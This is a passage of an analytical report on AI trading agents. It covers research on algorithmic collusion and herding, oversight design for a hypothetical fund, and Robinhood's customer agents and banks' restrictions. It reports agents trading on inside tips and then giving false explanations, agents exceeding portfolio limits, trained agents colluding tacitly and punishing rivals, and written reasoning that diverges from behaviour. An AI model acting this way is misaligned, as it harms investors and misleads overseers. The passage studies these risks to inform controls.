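Present evidence suggests that the imaginary £200 million fund described at the start could let its agent write research, provided that the fund controls what the agent reads. The main danger is that the agent turns inside information into a persuasive note and leaves out the source. A portfolio manager who then buys the shares may not know that the recommendation rests on a tip. The fund should keep confidential messages away from the agent and automatically record every document it opens. It should also require a second source for any news that could move a price, because models readily treated a fake headline as true.

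A trader who reviews the agent's proposed orders before approving them should not rely on the agent's explanation alone. When the agent traded on the tip in the simulations, its explanation was false or incomplete about nine times out of ten. The trader needs the record of what the agent read and enough time to check it. A separate program could flag any proposal that follows a message about the same company.

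At the third scope, the agent trades alone within fixed limits. Hard limits enforced outside the model work well against the failures that Ling and colleagues found in portfolio management, whatever target the agent is pursuing, but they don't stop an illegal trade of ordinary size. With a cap of £50,000 an order and £2 million a day, the agent could buy £10 million of shares in a takeover target in five days without breaking either limit. To detect such trades, the fund would need to compare the agent's trades with later company announcements, as it would for a human trader.

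The fund would also need to choose the return target carefully. Before launch, it should raise the target in a simulation until no lawful portfolio could meet it, and see what the agent does. The mandate should give the agent a permitted alternative, such as reporting that it cannot reach the target. If managers raise the target after launch, they should treat this as a material change and repeat the tests.

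The evidence is against letting the agent set its own limits. Seven of the eight models exceeded a fixed portfolio limit in at least 90% of their actions as soon as their target required it, and an agent that controlled the limit could raise it first. The fund could gain some flexibility by letting the agent lower its limits at any time but requiring a person to raise them. Someone would then have to be available within minutes during a crash to approve a larger sale, and the fund can estimate that staffing cost in advance.

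## Trading systems that learn to collude or move together

The tests and limits described so far apply to one agent at one firm, but other firms' agents trade in the same market. Agents that never communicate may still learn to compete less, and agents that share a model may all sell at once. In either case, other investors could lose money even if every firm passes its own tests.

### Why restraint pays when everyone practises it

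Suppose two funds know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both funds pay the final price. Neither can see the other's order.

| What the funds do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | $108 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | $106 | $1,800 each |
| Only one holds back | 300 and 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

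When both funds buy 400 shares, neither can do better by changing only its own order, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In a cartel, each fund would buy 300 shares and earn $200 more. But either fund could then gain another $225 by buying 450 while the other still buys 300, so the cartel needs a deterrent, such as retaliation. If both funds go back to buying 400 shares the next two times such a chance comes up, the fund that bought 450 loses $400, which is more than the $225 it gained.

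Other investors lose more because of the restraint, selling a share worth $112 for $106 instead of $108. The price also becomes less informative because it moves only halfway to the true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading algorithms can learn such restraint without any agreement or communication. They simulated a market in which a new asset trades in each period and pays out its true value at the end. The market has four kinds of participants:

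- Informed speculators, usually two, know the true value and choose how much to trade.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price falls below its long-run average and sell when it rises above it. They could be small investors who follow price charts, or pension funds hedging a risk.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent what. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to its estimate of the true value.

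The researchers measured collusion by comparing the speculators' average profit, π, with what they would earn in competition, πᴺ, and as a perfect cartel, πᴹ:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Competition gives a Δ of 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. In the example above, a profit of $1,750 each would give 0.75.

The speculators used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program kept a table with an estimated long-run profit, *Q*, for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updated one of them:

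new *Q* = 0.99 × old *Q* + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best *Q* in the next situation)

The programs chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. They had no information about who their rivals were or how the market set prices. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

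### Two routes to extra profit

The programs earned more than competition would allow in a wide range of markets, but they got there in two different ways.

**Punishment after a price signal.** When there was little noise and many information-insensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The price then reveals a good deal about how aggressively the speculators have traded. The researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. That program made a larger profit in that period, but in the next, both programs traded aggressively and did worse.

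To see what triggered this response, the researchers also added unexpected noise orders. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which continued more weakly in a second period. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the programs needed the price to sustain their restraint.

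The programs learned this without reasoning about their rivals. Aggressive orders did well early on, when rivals traded at random, but became less profitable once every program used them. Through occasional exploration, the programs then found that small orders earned more after a modest price move. Those orders led to another modest price move, so the same situation kept recurring. After a large price move, aggressive orders still had the highest estimated payoff, so the programs placed them, which produced the punishment.

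When there is a lot of noise, a program can tell little from the price about what the other speculator did, so punishment cannot work. The programs still made extra profit because they shared a learning bias, in which bad luck affected their estimates more than good luck did. Suppose a program tries a large purchase just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program takes a heavy loss, and it lowers its estimate of that order's value so far that it rarely tries the order again, which leaves the mistake uncorrected. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit, repeats the order, and soon finds that its estimate was too high and corrects it.

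Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs abandon too many of them. Any one program could earn more by trading more aggressively, but they all benefit as long as they all trade cautiously. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

| Market | What sustains the extra profit | What happens if one program trades harder |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, many information-insensitive investors | Punishment | Both trade aggressively next period and lose |
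| Much noise, many information-insensitive investors | Learning bias | The other does not respond |
| Few information-insensitive investors, any level of noise | Learning bias | The other does not respond |

Under both mechanisms, as collusion increased, prices reflected less information, were further from true values and moved more in response to a given order. In one low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 units a period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In a high-noise market, the speculators earned the same, but 20 of the 108 units came from noise traders.

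Dou and colleagues warn that restricting what trading programs can remember, in order to curb collusion, might prevent punishment but worsen the learning bias. A regulator would therefore need to know which mechanism was at work before choosing a rule.

### Tests with language-model agents

Dou and colleagues' programs had only a table of numbers, whereas a language-model agent starts with extensive general knowledge. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put such agents in a similar trading market and in a game where two firms set prices. They argue that high profits alone do not prove collusion, because a cartel must also punish members who deviate from the agreement. To test for such punishment, they copied a running market, made one agent in the copy act differently for one period, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original.

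No language model punished a rival in the trading market unless its instructions told it to. Without training, the models generally earned no more than they would under competition. Some hardly adjusted their orders to the size of the market. This alone made them appear to collude by a measure based on how much they traded. The same pair of models could look highly competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one.

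Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself. In one market, its profits were about 15% above the competitive level, as high as a cartel's. But it never responded to a rival, and it placed the same orders when it traded alone. It had learned a profitable trading pattern that costs the investors on the other side as much as a deliberate cartel would.

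The pricing game produced clearer signs of enforcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The researchers also trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. When two copies of the trained model played each other, they held prices above the monopoly level and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, although nobody had trained them to run a cartel. Competing firms could create the same situation by accident if they buy the same trained agent.

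The agents' written reasoning did not reliably predict their behaviour. Some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. A compliance team that searched agents' notes for such language would raise many false alarms and could miss patterns of behaviour that no agent had written down.

Tran and Yu also repeated the Q-learning experiment and found the learning bias. With little noise, however, they found only a weak response to a program that traded more aggressively, and doing so was still profitable. The trading market they describe has no information-insensitive investors, which may explain the difference. For now, there is better evidence that trading programs collude through the learning bias than through punishment.

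Other kinds of trading systems may have the same problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers trained with deep reinforcement learning settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

Tran and Yu caution that their results do not rule out collusion by language-model agents. They trained only small models and tested only a few of the most capable ones, all from OpenAI. Agents with longer memories or more ways to communicate might behave differently.

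### When many agents share a model

Collusion usually requires a few traders that interact repeatedly, whereas correlated behaviour, in which many systems act alike at the same time, requires only that they make similar judgements.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between language-model forecasters' errors on 50 questions. It averaged 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for models from different families. Because of this correlation, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Even a thousand different models would be equivalent to only about 2.5. Correlated decisions had the same effect in the bank's pilot. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than a single agent, which answered 70.2% correctly.

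The same arithmetic applies to trading. Suppose 100 funds each typically buy or sell £1 million too much of a share. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the combined error is typically £10 million. If any two funds' errors have a correlation of 0.40, the combined error is typically £64 million, and at 0.68 it is £83 million. Each fund's own record looks the same in all three cases.

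Economists have found that markets can set sensible prices even when individual traders are naive. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on traders making independent errors. Agents that run the same model or learned from similar data may make correlated errors.

Buying models from different suppliers may not stop trading systems from moving together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received misleading information, prices in the simulated market had a tracking error five to seven times that of a market with noise alone. If this pattern holds, each firm that upgrades to a better model improves its own forecasts but makes its errors more like those of other firms.

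Herding may be weaker in practice because real funds have different clients, time horizons, data and limits. A pension fund and a day trader could run the same model and still place opposite orders. Errors were also less correlated between model families than between copies of the same model. Acting together does no harm when the news is true, because it moves the price to the right level sooner.

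Nobody has measured the effect in a real market. Xia and colleagues found no studies of how large numbers of language-model agents together affect a market. They consider simultaneous selling plausible, for example when many agents reach their stop-losses at once, but they treat simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses.

### The Bank of England's warning and a framework for market-wide risk

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In November 2026 it also warned about how quickly agents could move deposits and investments. The committee has to act before a crisis, so it is reasonable for it to describe what could happen, but its warnings are not evidence that agents have already made markets less stable.

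Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, offers a framework for judging when the danger is greatest. It links five features of AI agents to a market's efficiency, liquidity, volatility and overall risk:

| Feature | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Depth of autonomy | How much an agent decides without a person |
| Heterogeneity | How much the agents' models and data differ |
| Execution coupling | How directly an agent's decision becomes an order |
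| Infrastructure concentration | How many firms depend on the same suppliers |
| Supervisory observability | How much of the agents' behaviour regulators can see |

Gong argues that risk to the whole market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms connect, distribute and govern them. One example is execution coupling, or how directly a model's output leads to trades. If 100 research agents misread the same headline, 100 portfolio managers receive a bad note, and some of them will notice the mistake or act on it hours later. If the same agents can place orders directly, all the orders may arrive within seconds. A firm that moves its agent from research to trading therefore adds to the risk for everyone, and adds more if other firms have already done the same with similar models.

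The framework remains largely untested. Its market model is stylised, and its only test on data is an exploratory study of how markets reacted when companies disclosed new AI-agent capabilities. Those reactions can show what investors expect from AI agents, but not whether autonomous agents make a market less stable. Gong says the study does not validate the full model. The framework gives a firm or a regulator a sensible list of questions, but it does not quantify how much autonomy is too much.

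### How much weight the results deserve

The collusion results come from very simple markets. Dou and colleagues' speculators know the asset's true value exactly and trade one asset at a time. Real traders are unsure of the value, hold positions for longer and face many more rivals. Δ generally fell when the researchers increased the number of speculators from two to nine, so collusion seems more likely in a small specialist market than in the shares of a large company. The study is a working paper, which the researchers were revising for the American Economic Review in July 2025.

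Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000. Programs are therefore unlikely to learn collusion from scratch in a live market. Dou and colleagues note that funds often train such systems in simulations before deploying them. That removes the time limit, but it is unclear whether separately trained programs would also collude. The programs in the study learned by trading against each other, while rival funds would normally train theirs separately, and Tran and Yu found that what an agent learns depends heavily on its training opponent. Collusion seems more plausible if rival funds buy the same trained agent or train against similar simulated opponents.

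People also herd and collude. In the 1990s, economists asked whether Nasdaq's market makers had implicitly colluded, and the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, came long before language-model agents. It is therefore fair to compare AI agents with the traders and algorithms they would replace, but no study described here does so in a live market. Human traders, however, differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not, and they usually act more slowly.

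Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because to collude means to have a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and competition authorities also look mainly for communication or shared intent. Trading that results from the learning bias would be especially hard to prosecute, because a regulator would have to accuse a firm of trading too little, and no firm has a duty to trade as aggressively as it can.

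Punishment is closer to what the law forbids, but it would still be hard to prove. High profits could come from skill, and prices can move together without collusion. Tran and Yu's method could provide better evidence, but an investigator would need working copies of both firms' agents and a realistic copy of the market. Even then, showing that an agent punishes its rivals would not prove that anyone at the firm intended it.

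### What a single firm cannot see

A program that trades cautiously would probably do well in a firm's approval process. Validators look for models that lose money or take too much risk, but this program earns more than competition would allow, and its small orders keep it far below every limit. Investors outside the firm lose money, and the firm's records don't show those losses.

Herding is just as hard to detect from inside one firm. In the example of the 100 funds, each fund's validators would correctly report a typical error of £1 million, whatever the other 99 were doing. A limit of £2 million a fund would rarely block an order, but it would let the funds sell up to £200 million together. Lower limits at every firm would reduce that total, but a firm that lowered its limit alone would give up profit and reduce the total by at most 1%.

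A firm can run some useful tests before it widens an agent's scope. It can put several copies of the agent in a simulated market, force one to trade more aggressively and see whether the others respond. It can also replace some copies with other suppliers' models and give them all the same false headline. If nearly all of them sell, the firm should assume that its rivals' agents will too, and that it may find few buyers when it most wants to sell. This risk gives the firm a selfish reason to keep positions small or to require a person's approval for large sales after sudden news.

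A firm cannot learn from these tests which models its competitors use. Developers and brokers each have only some of that information. A regulator could learn more by requiring firms to report which models can place orders and how much money each model controls.

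## Customers' own AI agents: Robinhood admits them, large banks refuse them

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, an American retail broker with nearly 28 million customers, began letting them connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. Less than five months later, several of the largest US banks were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. Customers who bring their own agent are its deployers, since they pick the model and write its mandate, usually without a validator or committee to review either. A broker that admits these agents would have to count them too if it had to report which models can place orders.

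### A separate account with a wide view

In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) said the agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use other companies' tools and data. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money, and the agent can trade only with that money. Robinhood sends the customer a phone notification whenever the agent trades, shows the account's gains and losses in its app, and lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap.

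The agent can trade only with the money the customer gives it, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone with $200,000 at Robinhood who gives an agent $2,000 risks 1% of the money on its trades, but lets the AI provider see all of it. An agent needs that access to judge whether the whole portfolio depends too heavily on one industry, but not to buy $100 of one share a week.

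A mid-June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Most look up information. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, another places orders, and a third cancels them. Agents could buy and sell shares but not sell short. None of the tools moves money out of Robinhood.

Robinhood said agents would show customers the details of an order before placing it "when appropriate". But a customer could tell an agent to trade without asking, and the agent had separate tools for simulating and placing orders, so the preview seems to have depended on the agent following instructions. The company launched a credit card for agents on the same day, with firmer controls. The cardholder sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change and can choose to approve every purchase.

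The main hard limit on trading was the balance of the agent's account, which caps the possible loss but not the amount of trading. Suppose an agent with $5,000 sells everything and buys something else once a day, and each switch costs 0.2% because of the gap between buying and selling prices. After 250 trading days, the account has lost 39% of its value, nearly $2,000, even if share prices have not moved. Every trade triggered a notification, but a customer who gets several a day may soon stop reading them, as Knight's staff did with their e-mails.

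Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents and is not responsible for losses from the agents' decisions, so the customer bears them. It also promises that, if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That comparison would be difficult with an outside agent, because the customer instructs it through the AI provider's system, and Robinhood presumably sees only the requests that reach its own tools.

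### Options, crypto and agents inside the app

Robinhood quickly expanded what the agents could do. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that Robinhood already let agents trade options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price) and planned to add crypto soon. On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, which need no technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer named an agent, chose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and gave it instructions in plain English. By mid-November, agents could also trade crypto, according to Finder, a financial comparison site.

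| Date in 2026 | What agents could do | Use that Robinhood reported |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Trade shares, through a customer's own agent | None yet |
| July | Trade options too | More than 70,000 accounts |
| 29 September | Run inside the app, with no outside agent | More than 150,000 customers |
| Mid-November | Trade shares, options and crypto | About 200,000 customers |

Agents still could not place orders that combine several options, which can lose more than the customer invested, and they could not transfer or lend crypto.

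The built-in agents also came with a better control. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn approvals off. Turning approvals off moves the agent from the second of the four scopes described at the start to the third. A fund would probably require a meeting and several signatures for that change. Customers who connected outside agents had to wait longer for the control, and Finder noted in mid-November that not all of them had it.

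Roberts also reports a feature called Loops, which would let an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions are met, or look for opportunities all night. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page still listed Loops as "coming soon". An outside agent could already do something similar. One of Robinhood's own example instructions is to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day.

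That instruction settles in advance what the agent will do, whereas "manage my savings prudently" requires a new judgement each time. An article on British insider-dealing law published by Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, shows that a person who sets a fixed rule can still influence the agent's trades. An executive tells an agent to keep shares in her employer below 25% of a £1 million portfolio, which holds £250,000 of them. She then moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares now make up 31% of what remains, so the agent sells £50,000 of them. If she moved the cash because she knew that bad results were coming, she may have traded on inside information without changing the instruction.

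Robinhood first tested the built-in agent with its own staff. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for these testers shows that they traded with their own money while the company was still building the approval setting. Their agents could run automated tasks as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day, and each run could place several trades. Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but, unlike a kill switch under the European rules, did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

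A staff trial is a sensible first step, but its terms were not those for customers, and the released product may work differently. The trial also used a single Anthropic model, while the public can choose among several models from two developers. A good result with one model would be weak evidence about the others, which may misread instructions in different ways. The trial's terms made testers responsible for any market manipulation by their agents, whether or not the testers intended it. The examples in the agreement include "marking the close", which the imaginary fund's agent discovered when it bought shares just before the market shut.

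### Many accounts, but no measured returns

Robinhood's figures describe activity. At the end of September, agents were making nearly 30 million requests a day. Roberts describes these as transactions, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) calls them tool queries. That is far more plausible, because the requests average about 200 a day for each of 150,000 customers, and an agent makes a query whenever it looks up a price or a balance.

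The agentic accounts had traded more than $1.6 billion by mid-November, according to Finder, an average of about $8,000 per customer since launch. A small group of customers may trade heavily while many hardly trade, and an agent can reach $8,000 quickly by trading the same $1,000 repeatedly. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others compared an agent's results with their own or set several agents against each other.

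None of these figures shows whether customers made money, how often an agent misunderstood its instructions, or how many people complained. Comparing the returns of customers who use AI agents with the returns of those who don't would not isolate the agents' effect, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Robinhood gave customers access gradually, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. If it chose the order at random, it could use its existing records to compare the total returns of customers invited early with those of customers still waiting. It could also use those records to count the losses that exceeded what people had told their agents to risk.

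Costs could be a problem for small accounts. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of the year and charges for other models by use. TradingPedia reports that data services from outside companies cost $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. A $30 monthly subscription costs $360 a year, or 18% of a $2,000 account.

Robinhood gains from giving agents wider scope, but its customers may not. Most of its first-quarter revenue came from customers' trading, largely because trading firms pay Robinhood for customers' orders. The Information points out that agents' orders might be worth less to those firms if the agents react quickly to news, or more if their strategies are easy to predict. In either case, Robinhood can profit from more trading while its customers lose money. A Morgan Stanley analyst welcomed the new agents partly because they could make each customer more active,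 though Morgan Stanley was reportedly blocking outside agents three weeks later.

There is still a reasonable case for the product. Many private investors hold too much of one share or never rebalance, and an agent can fix both problems cheaply. The news site Semafor expressed concern at launch about giving new technology to everyday investors who tend to panic when markets fall. An agent following a rule its owner wrote on a calm day might be less prone to rash selling than the owner. But the owner can tell it at any time to sell everything, and in the experiments with fake headlines the models sold everything without being told to.

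### What the AI developers control

A developer's restriction on its own product may not apply when another company uses the same model. In May, ChatGPT's finance features could analyse a person's accounts but could not trade, according to The Decoder. But Robinhood's instructions show customers how to connect ChatGPT to its trading tools by switching on the Developer Mode setting. By the end of September, customers could also use OpenAI's models to trade inside Robinhood's own app.

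The terms for Robinhood's testers give some idea of how a broker and a developer divide the work. Anthropic ran the model on its own systems, and Robinhood supplied the tools, the memory and the connection to the market. Their agreement barred Anthropic from training its models on testers' data and required it to keep the data secure. The testers' terms mention no rule from Anthropic on how much an agent may trade or when a person must approve.

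A developer could set such rules, for example by requiring brokers to leave approvals on for a customer's first 50 trades or to report each case in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It has less reason to do so than it might seem, because it does not bear the customer's losses and presumably earns more when an agent runs all night. But it is the only party that could see the same fault appear at several brokers at once.

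Neither the developer nor the broker sees everything an outside agent can do. A customer may connect the same assistant to Robinhood, private messages and an office e-mail account. If a message about an unannounced merger arrives in that account, the assistant is in much the same position as the agents in the insider-trading experiments. Mondaq warns that using separate AI products will not solve this if they share memory, passwords or stored data. Robinhood can restrict what its own tools do, but an order prompted by a confidential e-mail looks the same to the broker as any other order.

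### FINRA's list and questions from Congress

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, had described many of these risks on 27 January, four months before the launch. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists five:

- An agent may act without meaningful human approval, or beyond its intended scope and the user's authority.
- Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision afterwards.
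- It may store, disclose or misuse confidential information.
- A general-purpose agent may lack specialist knowledge, and a badly designed objective may lead it to act against investors or the market.
- The false statements, bias and privacy problems of other generative AI remain, and autonomy may make them worse.

Robinhood's separate account and approval setting address the first risk reasonably well, as long as the customer leaves approvals on. The activity feed records what an agent did but not necessarily why. Robinhood's design protects confidentiality poorly, since every outside agent can read all of a customer's accounts.

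FINRA was writing about agents that brokerage firms use themselves. Sheppard Mullin concludes that firms remain responsible for supervising AI-driven activities, but this doesn't settle whether a customer's agent counts as one of the firm's activities. British regulators say the deploying organisation stays responsible, which helps little when a private person deploys the agent.

Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following one is like taking a suggestion from the internet or a friend. This position is strongest for outside agents, which Robinhood neither chose nor built. It is much weaker for the built-in ones, because Robinhood selects the models and provides the tools. Robinhood gives these agents a tool for buying shares from the customer's account at any hour, which it does not give a friend. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) makes a similar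 point when it uses the term "execution layer" for an assistant that trades.

Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC a letter about AI trading agents on 23 June. The letter, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asks 13 questions and requested a reply by 31 July. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the lawmakers argue that calling the agents third-party tools could let brokers avoid the normal protections for investors. They also ask whether AI developers can be held accountable, and warn that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades. They want the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive technology. Such a rule would be directly relevant to a broker that earns more when its customers' agents trade more.

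The letter has no legal force, and its signatories all belong to one party. In mid-November, Finder's guide to Robinhood's product still mentioned the July deadline but did not mention a reply from the SEC. By then, eToro, Public, Webull and Coinbase had also opened their platforms to agents.

### What the banks restricted in October

On 22 October two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that major US banks were blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts and making transactions. Axios had already reported that banks were finding agents there. Gulf News and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* bring together what is known about individual firms:

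| Firm | What it restricts | What it allows or plans | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents | Not known | Unnamed sources |
| JPMorgan | Blocks agents that log in with customers' passwords | Is developing safeguards | Its chief executive discussed the restrictions on an earnings call |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to accounts | Its chief executive wants a person involved when money leaves | The Financial Times |
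| Citi | Does not let agents log in or make transactions | Read-only access through approved companies | The bank, in a statement |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Meta's assistant Muse | Is building a connection for balances and research | Its chief executive |

Citi, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon and Schwab's Rick Wurster have all publicly described restrictions, so there is little doubt that these exist. The claim that agents acted beyond their instructions is much less certain. It comes from people Axios did not name, as does the report that some agents contacted banks' call centres. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Neither Axios nor Reuters identified a customer who had lost money.

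A bank would also have trouble showing that an agent disobeyed the customer. It can see that something logged in, opened the payments page and tried to send $900, but it cannot read the customer's instructions, which are in a conversation with the AI provider. An unusual payment might be one the customer asked for or one the agent attempted without being told to.

Wurster, who receives a daily report on blocked attempts, put those by major agents at only "tens and twenties" each week. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent that works through the customer's own browser may be hard to tell from the customer.

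### Passwords, read-only connections and unintended payments

In many of the reported cases, customers had given an agent their username and password. An agent that logs in this way can do nearly everything the customer can, including paying a stranger, even if the customer asked it only to add up last month's spending. To revoke that access, the customer has to change the password.

With a read-only connection, the customer gives permission through the bank's own system, and the bank shares selected information with an approved company. The agent might see balances and past transactions but could not make a payment. Schwab plans to use MCP for this, the standard Robinhood uses for trading. As IBTimes UK explains, MCP does not make a connection read-only. Schwab has to refuse permission for everything except reading data, just as Robinhood has to confine trading to one account.

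Read-only access stops an agent from making payments, but it doesn't prevent every harm. The agent could report a false total that leads the customer to overspend, and a list of transactions reveals where someone shops, worships and sees a doctor. These harms are serious, but a stolen balance is harder to put right.

Nobody has settled who bears the loss when an agent uses a customer's password to make a payment she did not intend. Suppose she asks it to pay her $120 electricity bill. The bank would see the correct password even if the agent misread the amount and sent $1,200, paid a forged bill that arrived by e-mail, or moved her to another supplier and paid a $90 exit fee because she had once asked it to keep her costs down.

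If a customer says she never approved a payment her agent made, the bank can reply that she gave the agent access. A banking industry source told Reuters that activity cannot automatically count as unauthorised when the account holder has willingly shared the login, Gulf News reports. Responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved. It would be sensible to place each loss on the party best able to prevent it. That might be the developer when an agent accepts an obvious forgery, the bank when it ignores a payment ten times the usual size, and the customer when she switches off a warning. Applying this rule would require a record of what the customer asked for and what information the agent received, most of which the AI provider currently holds.

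Robinhood has avoided some of this uncertainty by making the customer accept all the risk in advance. Its separate account also keeps disputes small, since an agent with $2,000 of shares can seldom lose much more than that. A bank could let agents do more than it does now if it allowed payments only from a similar account, which would limit both the customer's loss and the size of any dispute.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

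On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to a news agency report carried by NDTV, her office was examining whether there were ongoing violations of state law. She declined to name the other companies. She said her office had been in touch with banks in Arizona, but would not name them or describe their answers. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

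Mayes announced an investigation but no charges, two days after California sued OpenAI in a separate case about product safety. Her word "infiltration" suggests that agents broke in, which goes further than the public evidence. Account holders had given their passwords to many of the agents reported in October. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they found agents that had obtained passwords without permission, or a developer that knew its product was making unwanted payments and did nothing. They might use subpoenas to obtain the conversations that banks cannot see and find out whether any agent went beyond its instructions.

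### Protecting customers or keeping deposits

The banks say they are protecting customers and themselves. They also have a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from payments. A customer with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% interest could earn another $780 a year by moving the money to a bank that pays 4%, but she might never get around to it. An agent could check rates every night and move the money by morning. Her bank would then lose cheap funding, and she might stop opening its app, where it offers her loans and credit cards.

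No bank has said that it restricts agents to avoid losing deposits, and the public reports contain no direct evidence of that motive. The restrictions are consistent with concern about either fraud or deposits. Either concern would lead a bank to let agents read balances but not send money, as Citi does. The need to protect customers is enough to explain a ban on shared passwords, which give an agent far more power than most tasks need. It also explains why Schwab, itself a broker, blocks unauthorised agents while it builds a safer connection.

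Robinhood's policy fits its own interests just as well, because it earns money when customers trade. The policy is also closer to the banks' than it first appears. Robinhood's trading agents can buy and sell within one account, but the tools it has described do not let them send the money elsewhere. Only the credit card allows an agent to pay outsiders, up to a limit. Restricting payments more tightly than trades makes sense for safety, because a customer usually still owns something they can sell after an agent makes a bad trade, but has nothing left of the money an agent pays to a thief.

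Banks' wish to keep deposits is not purely selfish either. If a rumour spread and thousands of agents withdrew their owners' money in the same minute, even a sound bank could run short of cash. But a bank could guard against a run by limiting agents' daily withdrawals instead of refusing every payment.

A bank trying to protect its customers and a bank trying to keep their deposits would make different decisions about one narrow kind of payment. A bank could let an agent propose transfers of up to $500 a day, only to accounts already in the customer's name, and require her to approve each one in the bank's own app. These limits would stop most theft and mistakes but still let her savings move to a rival. A bank concerned mainly with her safety has little reason to refuse, apart from the cost of building the system. If large banks offer agents that can pay bills and move money between accounts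 at the same bank, but still refuse this transfer, the more likely explanation will be that they want to keep deposits.

A complete ban also creates a safety risk. Customers who want an agent's help but have no approved way to get it may keep giving agents their passwords, and the bank will detect only some of those agents. Robinhood presented its launch partly as a replacement for such workarounds. An approved connection with tight limits would let banks see which agents are in use and switch off any of them.

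## Two contested frontier releases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

The banks that blocked customers' agents in October 2026 were limiting what AI systems could do after customers already had them. Developers decide earlier who can have a model at all. In 2026 two leading developers each held back a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because other people could misuse it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks.

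### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

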